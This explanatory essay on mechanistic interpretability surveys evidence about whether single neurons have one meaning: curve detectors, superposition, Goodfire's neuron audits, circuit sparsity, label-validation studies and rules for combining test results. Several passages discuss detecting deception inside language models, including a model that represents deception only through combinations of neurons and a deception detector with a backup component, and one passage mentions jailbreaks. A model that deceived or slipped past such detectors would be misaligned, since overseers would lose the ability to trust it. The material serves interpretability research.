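Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made wiring a large part of their case that certain neurons detect curves. They studied Inception V1, the photograph classifier on which Zimmermann and colleagues later tested visualisations. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. The researchers gave seven arguments:

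1. Feature visualisation: for each of these neurons, it produces images full of curves.
2. Dataset examples: photographs that strongly excite a neuron contain curves at the expected angle, and photographs that excite it moderately contain less perfect or slightly tilted curves.
3. Synthetic examples: drawn curves excite a neuron only near its preferred angle, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
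4. Joint tuning: as the researchers rotate a photograph that excites one neuron, its activation fades and the neuron for the next angle begins to fire.
5. Implementation: the weights into the neurons amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. Use: the later neurons that read them respond to shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Rebuilding by hand: artificial neurons respond much like the learned ones when the researchers set every weight themselves, following the method they found.

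Arguments 1 to 4 concern selectivity, and visual neuroscientists have long made similar arguments. The rest depend on the network's wiring. For argument 5, Olah and colleagues looked at the weights connecting simpler curve detectors in one layer to a neuron in the next. The weights from each simpler detector form a five-by-five grid of positions. When the simpler detector has a similar orientation to the later neuron, the positive weights in the grid trace a curve, so the later neuron fires when there is a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they suppress the later neuron.

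The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* tested whether one of these neurons, 3b:379, was responding to curves or to some other property of clocks, which appeared in many of the photographs that excited it most. In this network, a neuron's input is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much each earlier neuron had contributed. They then made images of what those earlier neurons respond to, which showed that 3b:379 had fired at the curves in the photographs.

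Cammarata, a co-author of the article, also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing the activations. When the neuron fired strongly, the picture almost always contained a suitable curve. But most firings were weak, and many of those came from pictures Cammarata had labelled "unrelated". The researchers argued that a weak firing should count for less because it has less effect on later layers, so they weighted each firing by its size. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 1 on 90 pictures and 30 on ten others, those ten account for 10% of the firings but 77% of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of 3b:379's activation.

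The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling mistakes and noisy pictures. Attribution revealed faint curves in many pictures where Cammarata had seen none. That supports their explanation but isn't an independent check, because the attribution images come from simpler detectors that themselves mostly respond to curves and lines. Drawn curves gave clearer results and raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average. But a barely visible change in a drawn curve's angle or curvature could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

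In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-built neurons with the learned ones and found that both sets responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of radii and angles. If their description had left out an essential step, the hand-built neurons would have responded differently. The similarity shows that the steps they described are enough to produce those responses to drawn curves.

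The learned neurons may still do other things. Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and that some rare pictures might activate the neurons for a different reason. None of the seven arguments involves switching the neurons off or on in the working network, so the claim that later layers use them to recognise shapes depends on interpreting the weights correctly.

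### A car among dog neurons

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to make wiring much harder to interpret. Inception V1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. Its strong connections to the next layer led to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected another pure car detector. They concluded that the network had spread the car feature across the dog neurons, which would let it represent more concepts than it had neurons for, and called this superposition.

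Suppose, for example, that four neurons each detect a different breed of dog. A dog of the first breed produces the activations (4, 0, 0, 0), and a car produces (2, 2, 2, 2). A later neuron can detect the car by firing when the four activations add up to more than 6, since they add up to 8 for the car and 4 for the dog. Another later neuron can detect the dog by subtracting a third of each of the other activations from the first, which gives 4 for the dog and 0 for the car. This method fails when several concepts appear at once. Two dogs of different breeds produce (4, 4, 0, 0), which also adds up to 8, so the car-detecting neuron fires by mistake.

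With *n* neurons, only *n* directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If networks made full use of these directions, researchers could learn little from the wiring of single neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that when one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight doesn't separate the 25 possible connections between meanings.

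The other famous example was a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition became the leading explanation for these neurons and a main reason for training sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to separate the concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible explanations. One is that the concepts may have directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. In a layer of two neurons, one concept might produce (1, 1) and the other (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

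### The examples reread

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of the car circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah had found in 2019. If the network had stored the car in the dog neurons for later use, some later neuron would have to recover it, as the neuron that adds the four activations does in the example. Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination" and attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation. The team never showed another such circuit, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

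Like argument 6 for the curve detectors, this argument relies on connections to later neurons. It removes the best-known example of superposition but doesn't show that networks never use it. It also depends on judging which outgoing weights are too small to matter, since a later neuron could in principle recover information about the car by combining many weak connections.

The case of the cat and car neuron is less settled. According to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had ruled out a shared feature because the images they optimised to excite the neuron contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. But such images may include anything that slightly raises the activation, so whiskers could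 appear even if the neuron responded mainly to a V shape. Showing the neuron V shapes without any cat or car would be a better test, and so would showing it cat faces and car fronts with the V disguised. The new account also has to explain why cat legs appeared in the optimised images.

Cammarata also ran a broader test of whether a shortage of neurons causes superposition. If it does, smaller networks should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of Inception V1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories but didn't combine more unrelated things. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture,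 with the same size and training data.

These results suggest that the old architecture, rather than a lack of space, caused much of the confusion. But they depend on people's judgements of what is easy to interpret, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. The difference between the two architectures is therefore better evidence than the figure of 99–100% alone.

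### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata and colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. Earlier estimates of interpretability were far lower. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, and that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

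Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to recursive generalisation, in which the set of inputs a neuron detects branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who followed the neuron through training could see how each input led to the next, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call them unrelated.

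The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on which activations are too weak to count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. It has one job if only strong activations count, and perhaps three if they all do. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs because it was judged using a tool that had only the preceding text as input, while the neuron was often responding where the next word would be "boat". In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. Cammarata regards all such figures as a rough guide. Because the definition is so flexible, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the claim, so tests of whether a label predicts a neuron's behaviour are more informative.

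*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests, run at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this type of model, a small component called the router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, and the other experts don't process that token.

They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, separately for each token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that most weak activations aren't necessary for the model's average performance, so researchers can ignore them when explaining it. That partly answers the worry about thresholds. It doesn't show that the strong activations have a single meaning, since a neuron that fired strongly at both cats and cars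 would also pass the test.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron on different inputs and how later parts used its output. They grouped the inputs by these circuits and called each group a mode. Two texts about different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron is part of the same circuit in both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

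Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and described them in ordinary language. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Detection: a language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a language model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token where it was highly active. Putting these estimates in place of the ablated neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
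- Generated text: a language model used the description to write text that excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The detection score is the weakest of these results. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a label as broad as "American places" might do almost as well, and the score doesn't give the share of false alarms for a concept that is rare in ordinary use. The generated text shows that the description captures something that activates the neuron, but only for its strongest activations, where visualisations also work best. Simulation is a stricter test because it checks the size of the activation as well as its presence, and measures success by the effect on the model's predictions. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and the best possible replacement would recover 0.08, then 73% means that the description recovered about 0.058.

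### What the neuron writes

We can also use a neuron's output to decide whether the neuron has one meaning. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that fires when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the same thing to the running total, a push towards the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron also shows why the sign matters, because its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output weights.

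To interpret what neurons write, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing. A neuron's output could still be mixed if its one fixed vector combined, say, "John" and "purple". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

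They also addressed two other objections to studying neurons. One is that the same direction might mean different things in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

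This evidence comes from output weights and interventions, so it supports a different claim from Cammarata's. The "John" neuron may have one clear effect, but that doesn't show that it detects one thing. A developer who read "John" as a description of its inputs would not expect it to fire at a question about password crackers. This difference between what a neuron responds to and what effect it has may also help explain why the neurons Shone and Dunlap tested did better at steering than at detection.

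Reading the output also has limits. The J-lens finds concepts that the model could express in words, so it could miss ways a neuron's output might matter to later layers that correspond to no word. A fixed vector may also have different effects at different strengths. The direction that Hewitt trained to steer towards four tasks illustrates this, although it was not a natural neuron.

### From neurons to whole behaviours

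If single neurons are readable, the next problem is how many of them it takes to explain something the model does. For narrow behaviours, the number can be small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are" after "The parents". They measured the lead *m*, the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit *C*, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average activation and calculated

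faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)),

where *M* is the intact model and ∅ is the model with every neuron under study replaced. If the lead is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything replaced and 4.8 with only the circuit working normally, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 95%. They also did the reverse, replacing the circuit and leaving the rest alone. In that case, the same fraction should be close to 0, because little of the lead should survive without the circuit.

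A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. Circuits of neurons were therefore as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, and they do not have an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from that output. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, from the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

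The picture looks less simple when the aim is to preserve everything a model predicts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token. For each model, the researchers found how many neurons it had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

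| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The model families cover very different size ranges, which probably explains much of the difference in the last column.

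These counts are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because the researchers did not label any neurons. They are also consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, which account only for the choice between two forms of a verb. But even 286,000 accurate labels for a single token would not explain how the neurons work together, and larger models would need more labels.

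inneratom-ai also questioned how far Goodfire's numbers reflect the neurons themselves. Goodfire had left one expert, which processes every token, out of the ablation. If it is included in the count, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the number needed down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when the researchers ignored the router and grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it there.

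The choice of text raises a similar doubt. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody anticipated, so descriptions of neurons should hold there too. The post reports no experiments but proposes several kinds of text to try, including nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and puzzles with new rules the model must work out from the prompt. It also suggests that an explanation of a model's behaviour should give us information we couldn't get from reading the prompt. The label "Colorado" for a neuron that fires at the word "Colorado" would not meet this standard.

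The news report on Cammarata's essay quotes three other researchers who doubt that the new results change much. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If a model represented deception only through a combination of neurons that each had some other job, a complete and accurate list of those jobs would not include deception.

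## Combining the kinds of evidence

Each of the five units in the toy networks has a different combination of results for selectivity, necessity and sufficiency, so the three tests together distinguish them. Tests on real components rarely give a clear yes or no. A component may fire on most dogs and a few wolves, and removing it may lower accuracy on dogs by a few points. Researchers therefore need a rule for combining the results, and their choice of rule affects which components they count as detecting a concept.

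### Testing the same labels in two ways

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score each label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 and tested those labels by observation (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023).

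For each label, another model, GPT-3.5, listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for strings that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those strings fitted the label. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels (recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence. On average, only 50% of the strings that made a neuron fire fitted its label (precision). The paper uses the names "recall" and "precision" the other way round.

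GPT-4's scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only at "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does. The label will almost always get a perfect score, although the neuron responds to only half of the concept. Among the 300 neurons, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score from the new test. The correlation might have been higher over a wider range of scores, since all of these labels had scored between 0.8 and 1.

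For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues needed tasks that the model always got right and whose answers depended on the concept. One prompt was "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons carry the year, copying their activations from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They wrote similar tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. They ranked neurons by the score of the relevant label and copied activations for a growing share of them, from the top 1% to a whole layer.

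On most tasks, neurons with relevant labels had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, except when the labels were about numbers. Neurons chosen by how well their activations matched the concept had much larger effects. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no single neuron that could change the answer by itself on any task.

These results are stronger evidence against the labels than against the neurons. Carefully measured selectivity did help to find neurons that mattered, though only in groups of hundreds. A neuron that affects the answer only in combination with others will also fail a test that requires it to change the answer alone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates three steps: dividing a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions.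 When a check fails, either the description or the division may be wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect both. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the words "related to", and it is unclear whether a label such as "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food. They also doubt that single neurons are the right parts to describe.

### Averaging the scores

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, combines several tests into one number. It covers ten neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each neuron gets four scores between 0 and 1 for its concept:

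- Selectivity is an estimate of the AUROC, calculated from the neuron's average activations and their spread.
- Causal impact depends on how far the model's final summary of a picture, a list of 640 numbers, moves when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- Robustness measures how close the neuron's average activation stays to its normal level when pictures contain noise, shuffled pieces or small adversarial changes. If the average halves or doubles, the score is 0.5.
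- Human agreement is the share of strongly activating pictures in which people recognise the concept. These include distorted photographs and synthetic images made to excite the neuron.

The overall score is the average of the four. The table shows four of the ten neurons.

| Concept | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
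| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

Bocini had chosen neurons that were already highly selective, so selectivity adds about 0.25 to every average and doesn't help distinguish the neurons. The mushroom neuron has the smallest causal impact of the ten and the fashion-model neuron has the largest, yet the mushroom neuron has the higher average because people recognised mushrooms more often. Across the ten neurons, those with higher causal impact tended to have lower robustness (a rank correlation of −0.76), so averaging the scores partly cancels a real difference between the neurons.

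The causal score also ignores the direction of the effect. It would be equally high whether doubling the mushroom neuron made the model's summary look more like that of a sailboat or more like that of a mushroom. The thesis presents the average of the other three scores as a better guide to human agreement than selectivity alone, but with ten neurons the correlation of 0.33 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.35). Bocini recommends publishing the four scores next to the average, and a reader can learn far more from them than from the average.

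### Requiring every test

One way to combine the evidence is to accept a label only if it passes every test. *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026) requires an interpretation to meet three criteria, which it calls completeness, falsifiability and relevance. Researchers had reported colour-selective units for years without holding them to several explicit standards at once. The paper's protocol combines ablation with tests on controlled synthetic images, natural images and altered inputs. Five units in three image models met all three criteria, including some that a colour excites and some that a colour suppresses.

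Five successes show that a single unit can meet strict standards, but they don't show that most units would. Colour is also unusually easy to test, because an experimenter can turn a red car blue and leave the rest of the picture alone, whereas making a paragraph deceptive changes what it says.

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, set numerical thresholds. The work began with a practical problem: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, had flagged only 27% of unsafe buildings in photographs taken after earthquakes. Fear makes people more cautious, so Zhou looked for parts of the model related to fear. The search used photographs that people had rated for emotion, sorted into neutral, happy, sad and frightening. Four measures of selectivity picked almost entirely different neurons, with at most 3% overlap between any two, so Zhou combined their rankings. Each emotion then had to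 pass two tests:

- Removal: setting the chosen neurons to zero has to lower recognition of that emotion by at least 5 percentage points. The loss must be greater than the average change for the other three classes, and greater than the loss from removing any matched control set.
- Steering: adding a direction for the emotion has to shift the model's answers towards it. Accuracy must stay at 85% of normal or better, and the model may not give that emotion as its answer for more than 80% of the pictures.

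All three emotions passed the removal test. Recognition fell by 12.9 points for fear, 8.6 for happiness and 5.7 for sadness. Fear and happiness also passed the steering test, but sadness failed it because at every positive strength the model answered "sadness" for nearly every picture. Averaging the two tests could have hidden this failure.

The removal test relies on small numbers of pictures. With 70 test pictures per class, the model classified nine fewer fear pictures correctly without the fear neurons, and four fewer sadness pictures correctly without the sadness neurons. Four was the smallest loss that could pass the test. Zhou reports that the loss for fear was 27 times the average change for the other classes, but that ratio depends on a change in one of the other 210 pictures. If two had changed, both in the same class, the ratio would have been 13.5. The control sets are more convincing.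 Zhou repeated the whole selection 20 times with shuffled emotion labels, and removing the resulting sets never did as much damage as removing the real one.

A more serious weakness is that the two tests examined different components. The removal test used 256 fear neurons from layers 17 to 27, while the steering test used a direction in layers 22 to 24, which contain only 51 of those neurons. When Zhou returned to the building photographs, adding the fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings the model flagged from 27% to 76%, but removing or amplifying the fear neurons changed that share by less than 3 percentage points. No single component had passed both tests, since the neurons were necessary for one task and the direction was sufficient to change a different one.

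The steered model also wrongly flagged ten of the 28 buildings that were not unsafe, up from none before steering, and it became slightly worse at telling unsafe buildings from the others. Steering had made the model more likely to say "unsafe" without improving its ability to recognise damage. A developer who steered a model's judgements about deception could mistake the same kind of shift for better detection.

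### A detector with a backup

Both rules handle redundancy poorly. Suppose a component detects deception perfectly but, like unit A in the toy networks, has a backup. If each test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the component scores 1 for selectivity, 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency, an average of 0.67.

Another component might fire at deception, jokes and fiction alike. Removing it stops the model from deceiving, and activating it makes the model deceive. It scores 0, 1 and 1, which also averages 0.67. However, the component with a backup detects deception perfectly, while this one would wrongly flag every short story. Requiring a pass on every test rejects both. Because of self-repair, this rule could often reject good detectors in language models.

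One solution is to remove the suspected backup as well, as researchers did with the areas that control monkeys' eye movements. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues on a region of the mouse cortex that prepares movements. Neurons in both hemispheres are active while the mouse waits to move. When the experimenters briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either hemisphere could keep the preparation going and restore the other, which silencing only one could not have revealed.

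By the same reasoning, unit A is necessary when its backup is absent. Finding the backup is difficult because a layer of 10,000 neurons contains almost 50 million pairs. A researcher can narrow the search to components with similar responses or connections, but still needs control sets of the same size, chosen at random.

It also helps to require only the tests that are relevant to the intended use. An alarm for deception needs good precision and recall at the rate at which deception really occurs. Whether the network could manage without the component matters less, though it has some relevance because the backup might work alone on unfamiliar inputs, and the alarm would then miss the deception. A developer who wants to stop deception needs evidence that removal works, and in this example would have to remove both components.

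### Tests that a wrong label would fail

Passing many tests means little if almost any component would pass them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability has relied too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and that researchers should state hypotheses which an experiment could prove wrong. They improve one hypothesis in stages:

1. Very weak: selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
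2. Weak: if selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons. This can be tested, but some neurons will be selective by chance, and finding them doesn't show that they matter.
3. Average: if selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy.
4. Strong: removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

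A strong hypothesis about a component predicts which inputs the network will handle worse without it, and by how much, and names a rival explanation that makes a different prediction. For a "dog" component, a researcher might write down beforehand that removing it will lower accuracy on dogs by at least 10 points and on other animals by less than 2. A real dog detector would still fail this test if a backup component took over when it was removed. The researcher should therefore also decide in advance what to conclude from a failure, and whether to look for a backup before giving up the label. Otherwise, they could explain away any failure by assuming there is a backup, and the hypothesis would no longer be falsifiable.

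The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a related standard, severe testing. Under this standard, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws (Mayo, 2026, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*). Her post discusses work by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues on whether neural networks recognise objects as people do. In one experiment, people and networks learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how the parts were arranged, and both seemed to succeed. But when the experimenters swapped the parts' positions, people changed their answers and the networks didn't. The earlier agreement was poor evidence of similarity, because a network that ignored the arrangement would have agreed just as well.

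More data of the same kind would not have helped. In a comment on the post, Bowers cites Centaur, a model of human behaviour that predicted withheld data better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and colleagues changed the materials in a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, while people recall about seven. Bowers also blames editors and reviewers, who in his experience prefer studies that find similarities. A researcher who disproves a neuron's label may face the same preference.

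A severe test of a "dog" label likewise depends on knowing what else the component might detect, so pictures of wolves and furry slippers are better tests than pictures of cars. Patching the whole layer as well as a single direction is also a severe test, because it exposes patches like the diagonal one.

### How much each result should change our minds

Bayes' rule makes the value of a test explicit. It multiplies the odds that a component is a detector by how much more often detectors pass the test than other components do:

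odds after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass | detector) / *P*(pass | not a detector).

Suppose one component in 100 detects the concept, so the odds that a given component does are 1 to 99. If 99% of detectors and 5% of other components pass a selectivity test, passing multiplies the odds by 19.8, to about 1 to 5. A component that passes therefore has only a 17% chance of being a detector. The chance is low because detectors are rare, just as false alarms are common when a concept is rare.

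The next two tests, removal and activation, are causal. In this example, 80% of detectors and 10% of other components pass each test, so each pass multiplies the odds that a component is a detector by 8. Passing one test raises the probability from 17% to 62%, and passing both raises it to 93%. The selectivity test is the most informative of the three, but it is not enough by itself.

The calculation also shows that requiring a component to pass every test would exclude many detectors. Among 10,000 components there would be 100 detectors, of which about 63 would pass all three tests, along with about five of the other 9,900 components. The resulting list would be 93% correct but would leave out 37 detectors. If a component passes the selectivity and activation tests but fails the removal test, the probability that it is a detector is 26%, higher than after the selectivity test alone. If backups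 are so common that only 40% of detectors pass the removal test, that probability is 52%. Failing the removal test is therefore weak evidence against a label in a network with many backups.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a non-detector that passes one test is no more likely than other non-detectors to pass the next. This assumption can fail when the tests share a dataset. For example, if every deceptive prompt in the dataset also mentions money, a component that detects money may pass one test for deception after another, because the tests all use prompts in which the two occur together.

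The middle column of the table assumes that only the two causal tests share prompts, so 60% of the non-detectors that pass one also pass the other, instead of 10%. The last column assumes that the selectivity test uses the same dataset too, so many of the non-detectors that pass it are already money components. Of these non-detectors, 60% pass the first causal test, and 80% of those pass the second, the same rate as for detectors.

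| Tests passed | Independent tests | Causal tests share prompts | All tests share a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Selectivity and removal | 62% | 62% | 21% |
| Selectivity, removal and activation | 93% | 68% | 21% |

Passing three tests that share a dataset is little more evidence than passing one. If deception and money occur together in the original prompts, testing new prompts in which they occur separately would be more informative than running another intervention on the old ones. Other shared choices can cause the same problem, such as using one language model to write the label, generate the test inputs and judge the results.

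All of these rates are invented, and researchers seldom know the real ones. They can estimate how often non-detectors pass by running the whole procedure on null models, and how often detectors pass by testing neurons whose function they already know, such as a classifier's output neurons. The starting odds are harder to estimate. If only one component in 10,000 detects the concept, three independent passes raise the probability to just 11%. The starting odds may be this low for someone who searches millions of features for one that detects deception.

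### Matching the claim to the evidence

How much evidence a researcher needs also depends on the claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability studies often claim more than their methods support. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level scheme. Observations support claims about association, and interventions support claims about what happens when someone changes a part. Counterfactual claims, at the third level, are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level.

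If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, the researcher can say that intervening there causes refusals under the tested conditions. But this is not evidence that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

Joshi and colleagues estimated how common such gaps are by having the language model Claude Opus 4.5 compare the methods and wording of 50 papers, with some human checking. Of 185 claims, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method allowed, or 47.0% when conventional phrases such as "the circuit" were excused. Typically, a paper used activation patching and concluded that a component "encodes" something. Many researchers probably use "encodes" loosely, but a developer who reads only the abstract may still take the stronger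 meaning. Seven language models that repeated the ratings agreed only moderately, and Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measured wording, not whether the findings were right.

The claim that a component is necessary for an output is counterfactual, because it means that the output would have been different without the component. Such claims are easier to test in a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can treat a patient and also see what would have happened without treatment. An experimenter can run the same prompt twice, with and without the component. The experiment can't settle what "without" should mean, however, which is another reason to name the type of ablation in the claim.

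Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component affects a behaviour from showing what it contributes, which matters even when every intervention succeeds. Removing a "dog" component could stop a model from naming dogs because the component recognises them, because it represents the word "dog" that the model is about to output, or because it passes on information about fur. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to say what operation the component performs and predict which later activations will and won't change. Cammarata and colleagues did something similar when they rebuilt curve detectors by hand.

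The table goes from weaker claims to stronger ones, although the claims about removal and activation are alternatives and neither implies the other.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the concept | A probe predicts the concept on new inputs, and does better than the same probe on a random network | Whether the network uses the information |
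| The component responds selectively to the concept | Good precision and recall at a realistic base rate, on inputs from a new source that include close alternatives | Whether anything reads the component |
| The behaviour depends on the component | Removal impairs the behaviour more than removing matched components does, and leaves other tasks mostly intact, with the replacement value stated | What the component contributes, and whether it responds to the concept |
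| Activating the component is enough to produce the behaviour | The predicted behaviour appears at natural strengths, and other changes of the same size do not produce it | Whether the component does this on ordinary inputs |
| The network uses the component to detect the concept | Selectivity, plus a predicted change in later activations and in the output when only the component's value changes, with suspected backups removed if necessary | Whether other components do the same job |
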